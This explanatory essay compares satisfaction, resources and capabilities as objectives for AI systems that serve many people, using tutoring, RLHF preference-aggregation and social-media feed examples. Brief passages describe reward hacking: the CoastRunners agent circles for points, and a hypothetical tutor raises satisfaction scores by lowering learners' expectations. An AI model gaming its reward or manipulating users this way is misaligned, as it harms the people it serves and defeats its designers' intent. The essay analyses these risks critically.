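# Capabilities, resources or satisfaction as the objective for AI serving many people

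## What an AI system serving many people could be asked to improve

Someone has to choose the objective that an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues. The choice is easy for a chess program, because the point of the game is to win. It is harder for a multi-stakeholder system, one whose behaviour affects several people or groups with different interests, including people who do not use it. An AI tutor that a city offers to its residents, for example, affects the learners who get its time, those who get less of it than they need, and the parents and employers who rely on what the learners know. The city could ask the tutor to keep its learners satisfied, to give each of them a fair share of its time, or to widen what each of them is able to do. These aims often lead to the same decisions, but when they conflict, the outcome depends on which one the designers specified.

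Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for governments in work on social justice. A government that wants to treat its citizens as equals still has to decide what should be equal. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Amartya Sen (1979) argued that neither satisfaction nor resources is a complete answer, and proposed looking at what people are able to do. Most of the arguments apply to AI with little change, though an AI objective also has features that a public policy lacks.

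### Measure and rule

Any principle for distributing things has two parts, a measure and a rule. The measure is what we count when comparing people's situations, such as their satisfaction or their money. The rule is how what we count should be spread across people, such as equally, for the largest total, or to the worst-off first. "Equal incomes for all" uses income as its measure and equality as its rule. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Alan Lundgard (2020) criticizes computer scientists who work on fairness for often combining the two into a single "fairness metric", such as equal predictive accuracy. Someone who dislikes the result then cannot tell whether to change the measure or the rule.

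Each rule has its own weakness. Sen shows the problem with maximizing total utility, the economists' word for satisfaction. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility as a "pleasure-wizard" from any given income, and each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last for both. A planner who wants the largest total would divide the money so that one more unit would add the same utility whoever received it. The pleasure-wizard would then have more income than the disabled person, who would have both less money and less satisfaction from any given amount of it.

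Worst-off-first ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. If two outcomes tie there, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on upwards. Social choice theorists call this leximin. With two people, leximin ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, because 2 is more than 1 and the size of the other person's loss does not matter. The number of people does not matter either, so the worst-off person's interest prevails against that of one other person or of a billion. Sen reports a theorem that rules out the obvious compromise of giving the worse-off priority only in conflicts between exactly two people. If a rule has to rank all possible outcomes, whatever the utilities, and has to rank any two of them using only information about those two, then priority in two-person conflicts entails priority over any number of people, which is awkward for a system with millions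 of users.

Plain equality picks out the perfectly equal outcome but does not rank two unequal ones. Leximin is one way to complete the ranking.

All these rules work with measures other than utility, so choosing a measure does not determine which rule to use. Sen notes at the end of his lecture that one could equalise an index of capabilities, maximise its total, or apply leximin to it.

### Satisfaction, resources and capabilities

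Preference satisfaction is the degree to which people get what they prefer. The term "utility" covers both this and contentment, and welfarism is the view that outcomes should be judged only by how much welfare, in one of these senses, each person has. The main reason for counting satisfaction is respect for people's own judgement. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), calls this preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good for somebody, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The main objection is that people adapt their wants to their circumstances. Sen imagines a disabled person who is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature, expects little, or believes he will be rewarded in the after-life. A planner who equalises satisfaction would have no reason to give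 him extra help, although he still has trouble getting about.

An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered or reshaped to fit poor options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* quotes a passage in which Sen lists beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives, who "tend to come to terms with their respective predicaments". In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) concludes that a policy based on women's current preferences and satisfaction will therefore favour the status quo.

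Harsanyi offers a partial reply. He would not count manifest preferences, the ones people show in their behaviour, because these may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He would count true preferences, the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He would also exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice entirely. This corrects for mistakes but does less about adaptation, because someone with few prospects who hopes for little may have the facts exactly right.

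Still, the concept of an adaptive preference is less secure than its frequent use suggests. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) calls it controversial and objects that Nussbaum relies on it without giving a clear account of it. This matters in practice because whoever declares a preference adaptive claims some licence to override it, and contentment that comes from low hopes can look the same from outside as contentment that comes from a cheerful temperament.

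A resource is a means a person can hold or use, such as money, computing time, information or a legal right. The philosopher John Rawls, in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), compares citizens by a broad set of resources that he calls primary goods: the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The main reason for counting resources is that people who disagree about how to live can still agree on what to count. Rawls argues that citizens need roughly the same means whatever their final ends, and that the public can see who has what without examining anybody's psychology. The main objection comes from Sen, who calls this focus on goods "fetishism" because goods matter for what they do for people, and the same goods do much more for some people than for others.

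A conversion factor is a personal or social condition that determines how much a person can do with a given resource. Some are bodily, such as pregnancy, which increases the nutrients a woman needs to be well nourished, or intestinal parasites, which increase the food a person needs. Others come from the surroundings, such as a cold climate that makes heating expensive. According to Nussbaum, Sen is most interested in those that come from entrenched discrimination. For example, where custom discourages women from studying, it usually costs more to teach a woman to read and write than to teach a man.

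Rawls knew of the difficulty and set part of it aside. He assumed that all citizens have physical and psychological capacities within a normal range, and hoped to extend the theory to hard cases later. Sen answers that health, climate, working conditions and even body size vary so widely that most people are exceptions. Rawls's position is stronger on differences in taste. He holds that a person who is distraught without expensive wines should get no larger income than one who is content with milk, bread and beans because, as Sen summarises the argument, people are responsible for their own ends. A planner aiming for equal satisfaction would have to pay for the wine. Rawls also meant primary goods only for comparing citizens under the main institutions of a society, and said that their use elsewhere was another matter entirely. Engineers who use them in software, as some machine learning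 researchers have done, therefore need their own argument for doing so.

The remaining measure is capabilities, which are defined in terms of functionings. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as reading, being healthy or taking part in public life. A capability set is all the combinations of functionings that a person could really achieve and choose between, which excludes options that exist only on paper. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote and nobody would stop her, but the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote even though she has the formal freedom to do so. People with the same functioning can also have different capabilities. A person who fasts may be as badly nourished as a person who starves, but only the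 person fasting has the option to eat.

The main reason to count capabilities is that this measures what goods do for people without dictating what people should do. Nussbaum gives the example of the American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in political life but endorse other citizens' right to vote. A government that secured the capability to vote would let them abstain, whereas one that aimed at the functioning, voting itself, would make them vote. The main objection is that somebody has to decide which capabilities count and how much. Sen himself calls the weighting problem serious and says that any application must depend on the culture. Nussbaum is more critical. She thinks "freedom" is hopelessly vague as a goal, because some freedoms are trivial, some are bad, and many limit others, as a firm's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. She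 therefore lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and holds that a just society guarantees everyone a threshold level of each.

Sen declines to fix a list of capabilities because he thinks the people concerned should settle it by public reasoning. People can agree on how to rank some options even when they disagree about how much weight each capability should get. Suppose, to adapt an illustration from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four would rank one unit of literacy with two of health above two units of literacy with one of health.

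Lundgard describes a tension underlying this dispute. A measure of justice should be sensitive to people's differences, and it should also be public, meaning that anyone can read and verify it. Defenders of resources argue that no measure can be both, because learning what each person can really do takes a great deal of information, some of it private, and comparisons between people in different situations become unclear. Capability theorists deny that the conflict is unavoidable, but they still bear the burden of showing that a sensitive measure can also be verified.

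### Twelve hours of tutoring

Suppose a city's AI tutor has twelve hours to divide among three people, and the city tells it to treat them equally. Ann and Cara each master two tasks per hour of tutoring. Ben masters one, because he uses a screen reader (software that reads the display aloud), which slows him down. Before the lessons start, Ann and Ben each have a satisfaction score of 2, while Cara, who has learned to expect little, has a score of 8. Each hour of tutoring raises a person's score by one point.

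If the city counts resources, everyone gets four hours. If it counts satisfaction, the tutor looks for the highest level *s* that all three can reach in the time available. Reaching it takes *s* − 2 hours each for Ann and Ben and *s* − 8 for Cara. These add up to twelve when *s* is 8, so Ann and Ben get six hours each and Cara, who is already at 8, gets none. If the city counts capability, here the number of tasks each person becomes able to do, reaching a common level of *t* tasks takes Ann and Cara *t*/2 hours each and Ben *t* hours. The total is 2*t*, so *t* is 6. Ann and Cara get three hours each, and Ben gets six.

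| What the city equalises | Hours (Ann / Ben / Cara) | Tasks mastered | Final satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 4 / 4 / 4 | 8 / 4 / 8 | 6 / 6 / 12 |
| Satisfaction | 6 / 6 / 0 | 12 / 6 / 0 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Capability | 3 / 6 / 3 | 6 / 6 / 6 | 5 / 8 / 11 |

Every row applies the same rule, equality, so the differences between rows come only from the measure. Cara masters eight tasks under equal hours, six under equal capability and none under equal satisfaction. Under equal satisfaction she is taught nothing because her expectations are low, and this is unlikely to raise them. Under equal hours, Ben masters half as many tasks as each of the others, which a log of hours would not show. Under equal capability, the three master 18 tasks in total, compared with 20 under equal hours, and Ann and Cara each master two fewer.

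With the same measures, a worst-off-first rule gives the same divisions as equality here, because the tutor can keep giving time to whoever is behind until all three are level. The two rules differ when time is short. With three hours instead of twelve, Ann and Ben could each reach a satisfaction of only 3.5, and Cara would still be at 8. That outcome is acceptable under worst-off-first, but the tutor could reach strict equality of satisfaction only by making Cara less content.

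If the city instead aims for the largest total, how it divides the time matters only when it measures tasks. Hours add up to 12 and satisfaction to 24 under any division, but the number of tasks is highest, at 24, when Ann and Cara share all the time and Ben gets none. Sen's complaint about the pleasure-wizard applies here too, with capability in place of utility. A measure that is sensitive to Ben's disadvantage protects him under equality but leaves him with no time under the largest total.

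One could keep the simpler measure, hours, and change the rule for dividing them, so that Ben gets twice as much and the split is three, six and three. Lundgard considers this approach and explains why capability theorists reject it. Extra resources may not help a disabled person overcome a structural barrier or an employer's prejudice, and compensation can imply that disabled people are pitiful. A simpler problem in the tutor's case is that nobody could have arrived at the factor of two without first looking at what Ben can do with an hour. Looking at that also reveals a better remedy than extra time. If the city made the tutor work properly with screen readers, so that Ben too mastered two tasks an hour, four hours each would bring all three to eight tasks. Ben would gain four tasks compared with the original equal split, and nobody would lose any.

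The example avoids most of the practical difficulty of using the capability measure by assuming that the tutor knows how fast each person learns, that all tasks are worth the same, and that a count of tasks can stand in for a capability set. A formal model would have to represent the available combinations of tasks, not just their number.

### What is peculiar to an AI objective

Officials who administer a slightly wrong measure can notice an absurd result and make an exception, but an AI system may not be able to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) focuses on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and describes the resulting systems as very powerful optimisers. Since designers can rarely write down everything they care about, the system will probably optimise a proxy,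 a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. In his example, an artificial agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners was rewarded for its score. It went in circles, collected a high score and never finished the race. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost right, maximising it can be disastrous.

This style of training can also determine the rule before anyone has discussed it. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. He thinks it likely that engineers will find it easier to build AI that follows theories with this structure than theories that require only enough for everyone, or that give individuals rights that hold even when violating them would raise the total. Suppose a designer rewards the tutor with one point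 for every task that any learner masters, without thinking about distribution. The designer has still chosen to maximize the total, and the tutor's best policy is to leave Ben without a lesson.

A reward also needs a signal, which some measures supply much more easily than others. Hours can be read from a log. Satisfaction has two readily available sources: revealed preferences, inferred from behaviour such as clicking or lingering, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Both are less informative than they seem. Gabriel explains that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, so inferring people's goals from their actions requires contestable assumptions about human rationality. Behaviour also provides no information about choices a person never faces.

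Capabilities are harder to measure than satisfaction or resources, because a capability set includes everything a person could have done but did not, and a record of behaviour does not show those options. A system that logged only meals could not distinguish a person who chooses to fast from one who has no food. Designers therefore always have a practical reason to prefer satisfaction or resources, whatever their philosophical views, although the convenience of a signal is no evidence that it tracks the right thing.

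An AI system can also influence the people it measures. Sen's contented poor adapted to circumstances that no planner had arranged to raise their satisfaction scores. But a tutor that talks with its learners every day helps shape what they hope for, and its reward may depend on the result. In the example, if the tutor talked Ann and Ben down to Cara's expectations, each of them would start at 8 instead of 2. Total satisfaction would rise by 12 points, as much as all twelve hours of teaching would add, without anyone mastering a single task. A reward for satisfaction does not favour teaching over lowering expectations. A tutor with a resource or capability objective would gain nothing from lowering expectations, because this adds neither hours nor tasks mastered. However, a tutor rewarded for the number of tasks mastered could still steer its learners towards whatever is quickest to learn.

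## Combining people's preferences in one model

Most developers train AI assistants to satisfy people's preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect many people's judgements about which of two responses is better, turn these into a single score, and train one shared model to score well. People disagree, so the procedure must contain some rule for combining their judgements, but developers seldom choose that rule deliberately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a review of alignment methods, finds that RLHF resolves disagreement between raters only implicitly and rarely draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences.

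### From paired responses to a shared model

Developers start with a language model that already gives passable answers. They sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a rater which is better, and repeat this across many prompts and raters. Then they fit a reward model, which assigns a score *r*(*a*) to each response *a*. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose *a* over *b* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

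Finally, developers train the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the response's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. When λ is small, the response with the highest reward gets almost all the probability, even if its lead is slight.

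The reward model's input does not identify the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) counts the rater's identity as "hidden context", its term for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's input.

### Three explanations of fractions

Suppose the city's tutor can explain fractions densely, plainly, or in a mixture of the two styles. Of the learners, 60% read fluently and 40% read with difficulty. The table shows how many points each explanation is worth to each group, assuming for now that a point means the same to everyone.

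| Explanation | Worth to the 60% / the 40% | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash product | Value to the worse-off group | Pairwise votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 / 2 | **6.8** | 5.3 | 2 | **60%** |
| Mixed | 7 / 5 | 6.2 | **6.1** | 5 | 50% |
| Plain | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** | 40% |

The three rules select different explanations even though the measure is the same. The weighted sum multiplies each group's value by its share of the population and adds the results. The dense explanation scores highest under this rule, with 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The weighted Nash product raises each value to the power of the group's share and multiplies the results. The mixed explanation scores highest here, with 7^0.6 × 5^0.4, or about 6.1. The dense explanation does worse than under the sum because a value near zero pulls the whole product towards zero. Worst-off-first selects the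 plain explanation.

The last column shows the results if the learners vote on pairs of explanations and always choose the one worth more to them. The dense explanation gets 60% of the votes against either rival. The mixed one gets 40% against the dense one and 60% against the plain one, an average of 50%. A reward model fitted to these votes ranks the three in the same order as the column.

This follows from a general result that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. When raters have hidden differences, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response separately. The result holds because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its recorded one, and responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates.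 Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

For the tutor, the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the original model gave the three explanations equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained tutor gives the dense explanation 93% of the time and the plain one less than 1%, even though the votes split 60 to 40.

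A Borda count also depends on which other responses are on the list. If we add a paraphrase of the mixed explanation that everyone likes very slightly less, the mixed explanation wins every vote against the paraphrase. Its average rises to 67% while the dense explanation stays at 60%, so the mixed one now comes top, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Language models often generate near-copies like this. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but designers then have to decide what counts as close. Many developers also take the majority verdict on each pair before fitting the scores. In the example, this step, which looks like data cleaning, puts the dense explanation back on top.

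Raters can also exploit the rule. If the learners who have difficulty reading falsely claimed to prefer the mixed explanation to the plain one, the mixed explanation would average 70% and beat the dense one, even without the paraphrase. Those learners would then get an explanation worth 5 to them instead of 2.

Real reward models cannot score every response separately, because they have to generalise to responses that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem of Ge and others showing that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others can reverse a unanimous preference on one pair.

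### What the votes leave out

In a second hypothetical city, the fluent readers value the dense, mixed and plain explanations at 6, 5.5 and 5, and the others value them at 1, 5 and 9. Everyone ranks the three as they did in the first city, so the votes are the same. But the weighted sums are now 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6, so the dense explanation, which was best in the first city, is worst in the second. A method that uses only the votes must treat the two cities alike.

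Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic hypothetical. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

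If people pick the better response more reliably when the difference is larger, vote shares carry some information about how strongly people feel. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. With a difference of three points, the better response is chosen 95% of the time, and with a difference of six, 99.8%, so a very strong preference counts for barely more than a strong one. Asking each person more than once also helps. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, while two per person can reveal the mix of types under fairly mild conditions.

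Knowing how strongly each person feels would still not be enough, because the rules compare one person's values with another's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities as comparable exactly when they share a unit of measurement. Suppose each point reported by the first city's 40% is worth three of anyone else's. Tripling their values changes the weighted sums to 8.4, 10.2 and 9.9, so the mixed explanation wins. It also wins under worst-off-first.

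Tripling one group's values doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. The result does depend on where zero lies. Adding ten points to each of the 40% group's original values gives the dense explanation the highest product. Comparisons cannot determine where zero is because they identify utilities only up to an added constant, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes.

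Researchers often get a common unit for comparing people's preferences by assuming that everyone chooses with the same reliability. This makes a careful rater seem to have stronger preferences.

### How much satisfaction can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly a trained model can do on average utility. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is highest, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably people choose the response they like better.

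Some loss is unavoidable, because with one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + *e*^−β)/(1 − *e*^−β). At β = 5, a person who finds one response perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. This distortion can grow exponentially in β once the model has to stay close to the original, and has no limit under some ways of sampling the pairs.

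An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise votes, without scoring the responses. (It is unrelated to the Nash product, despite the name.) In the tutor's case it would give the dense explanation every time, because that one beats both alternatives. So 40% of the learners would get an explanation worth 2 to them, even though this method has the best possible guarantee for the average.

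These bounds are for the worst possible populations, and losses in ordinary cases may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have given 28% more utility than the learned one. Their own method, which gives different mixtures to different groups, reduced this gap to 8%. It matches the optimal worst-case bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap.

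Serving people differently removes much of the conflict. A tutor that gives fluent readers the dense explanation and everyone else the plain one achieves a weighted sum of 8.2, which no single explanation can match. But this requires knowing who belongs to which group, and it doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone, such as what to include in a shared syllabus.

### Training with the groups in view

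If one model has to serve everyone in the same way, designers can at least choose openly how to combine people's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort raters into groups by the pattern of their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. To show why a single reward fails, they ran a test with film reviews in which a majority of simulated raters wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The model trained on pooled ratings wrote very positive text and ignored brevity entirely. They also prove a lower bound on how far such a model falls short for a group, and the bound rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

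In the fractions example, their rule would choose the plain explanation even if only 1% of the learners read with difficulty. At that share, the Nash product would already have switched to the dense one. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the Nash product as its main rule, to balance overall welfare with protection against severe imbalance. It also shows that replacing the Nash product with the sum or with worst-off-first leaves the statistical rate of learning unchanged, so the amount of data is not a good reason to prefer one rule to another.

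Fitting a separate reward model for each group does not make the groups' scores comparable. Each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on how the engineers line up the scales. Keeping the groups apart can still help. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report that doing so raised accuracy in matching preferences from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They tested this in a controlled setting without noise, so the gains may be smaller with real raters.

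### Whether preferences are the right target

There is still a strong case for working from preferences. People can recognise a good response more easily than they can describe what makes it good, so comparisons capture standards that no designer could specify. The data are also easy to collect. Asking people also respects their judgement, as Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy requires, provided that the raters are the people the system affects. Often they are paid contractors who do not represent any particular group, and they can give flattering responses high ratings.

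Harsanyi also proved a theorem that alignment researchers cite in favour of adding up people's preferences. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, on which a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average value of outcomes. If they also have the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because he thought an impartial chooser should imagine having the same chance of being anybody.

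In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the views, which they call "preferentist", that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should aim to satisfy them. They object partly that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not think them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in the secure country would settle the matter, and for her it may not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equal. The rating process hides the problem, since a rater who must pick one of two responses records a preference even without having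 one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the same point about behaviour. If someone with no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona goes to Lisbon, the trip looks like a preference for Lisbon.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work where people do trade their values off, such as when they buy groceries, plan a journey or do maths homework. A single score is therefore probably safe for a fractions tutor, but not for an assistant that advises people on careers or emigration. Designers can also use several scores and leave some options unranked, but they must then decide what the system does when no option ranks above all the others.

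Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other main objection is that some preferences are not acceptable guides to action. Expected utility theory constrains how a person's preferences fit together but does not limit their content. If most raters do not notice demeaning stereotypes, a model that accurately pools their ratings will reproduce the stereotypes. The wording of the question also matters. Users who say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories may not think it is right for the model to do so, and nobody has asked the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers might give the copyright holders a veto, or rely more on raters whom a given harm would affect, who also tend to know more about it.

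A preferentist can reply that the system should satisfy informed preferences, which are much like Harsanyi's true preferences. Engineers could try to estimate them by modelling raters as people with limited time and knowledge, then inferring what they would choose on reflection. This deals well with oversights, since a rater who missed a stereotype may object once somebody points it out. But nobody can observe an informed preference, so developers train the system on their own estimate of it, which gives up some of the respect for people's judgement that made preferences attractive. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences has a similar drawback, because it relies on a moral standard that doesn't depend on what people prefer.

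Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's values also change for reasons other than learning, such as adapting to poor options. They would treat ratings as evidence of what matters and train each system to follow norms for its role that the people concerned agree on. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such norms can be incommensurable too.

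## Ranking feeds by engagement

Social media companies mostly infer what people want from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, whereas developers of AI assistants at least ask raters which of two responses they prefer. The companies treat engagement as a revealed preference and rank posts to produce more of it. Several research teams have compared the resulting feeds with what users say they want.

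### How a feed scores a post

A feed starts with a pool of candidate posts. For each post, machine learning models estimate from people's past behavior the probability that this user will take actions such as liking, replying to or sharing it. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results to get the post's score, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

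Twitter, now called X, published its ranking weights in 2023. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this as a first for a major platform. The April 2023 version of the algorithm predicted ten user actions, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The code that X released in January 2026 predicts fifteen, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The fifteen include the time a user spends on a post, as well as blocking, muting, reporting and pressing "not interested", which have negative weights.

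The weights on different kinds of engagement can differ widely. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in the version Twitter first published, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose the feed could show a user, Dana, either a friend's post about a cycling route or a politician's jibe at people like her. She enjoys her friend's posts and dislikes the politician's, but she sometimes replies to the politician to argue.

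| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's route | Politician's jibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 2% |
| Retweet | 1 | 4% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 1% | 8% |
| **Score** | | **0.46** | **2.18** |

The jibe scores far higher than the friend's post, and nearly all of its score comes from replies. If a reply were worth the same as a retweet, the friend's post would score higher, 0.20 to 0.10. The jibe ranks first only when the weight on replies exceeds about 2.4.

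Dana could press "not interested", but people seldom do. If the chance of her pressing it is 3% for the jibe and zero for the friend's post, the button would need a weight below −57 for the friend's post to rank first. Every time she argues with the politician, she gives the models more evidence that she replies to posts like his. If the predicted chance of a reply rises from 8% to 12%, the jibe's score rises to 3.26.

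The problem lies in inferring preferences from behaviour. When Dana replies, the jibe is already on her screen, and she is choosing between answering it and scrolling past. Her reply is good evidence that she preferred answering, but weak evidence that she wanted to see the post at all. Her behaviour also doesn't show that a reply is worth 27 retweets. The company chooses that number, usually after testing versions of the feed on different groups of users to see which keeps people coming back.

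### What users say about the posts they get

Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. To find out whether people also preferred the posts, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, covering the page so the person did not see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

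Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order. For each one, they reported which emotions they thought its author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its ideological leaning and its hostility towards their out-group (the other political side). Milli and colleagues published the audit in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

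People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts will get an angry feed under any ranking. Comparing the engagement timeline with the newest tweets shows how much anger the algorithm adds. The tweets it selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger. If anger were spread along a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement timeline would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological one. Partisanship and out-group animosity each rose by 0.24 SD. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but 0.12 SD happier.

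Participants' stated preferences were more mixed than the emotional results might suggest. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. So engagement is a weak guide to what people want to see in general, and a misleading one for politics.

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a different timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore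 give people more of what they already agree with. In a variant, breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase exposure to the user's own side.

The pool had only twenty tweets, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them, so it may have included few civil tweets from opponents. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also affects the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it rewards, but the audit doesn't measure these effects.

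More recent work suggests that replies are a large part of the problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers had 715 American users of X fill in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*). They then rated the posts in each user's algorithmic feed and feed of followed accounts on the same values. Posts from followed accounts reflected what users said they valued, while the algorithm tended to amplify posts that went against those values.

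People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein says he does not know why, though X may simply have more right-wing content for them to argue with. The study was observational, so it cannot show on its own that replies caused the mismatch.

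Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported that part of the explanation. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X had multiplied its influence by 15 for posts by friends, which he claimed cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figure. The same change in Dana's feed would raise her friend's score from 0.46 to 4.24, well above the jibe's. The platform wouldn't need to ask her anything, because a reply to a friend is usually friendly. A platform can evidently improve a behavioural proxy a good deal by considering what each action normally means.

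It is harder to say what should replace the proxy. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set their own weights on a list of values, the resulting order did not correlate with the order of their engagement feeds. But people also care about the mix of posts. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged news feeds as wholes, looking for diversity and a balance of perspectives, and traded relevance off against trustworthiness. X's 2026 ranking model scores each post without regard to the others in its batch, and such a score cannot represent a wish for balance, however carefully someone sets the weights.

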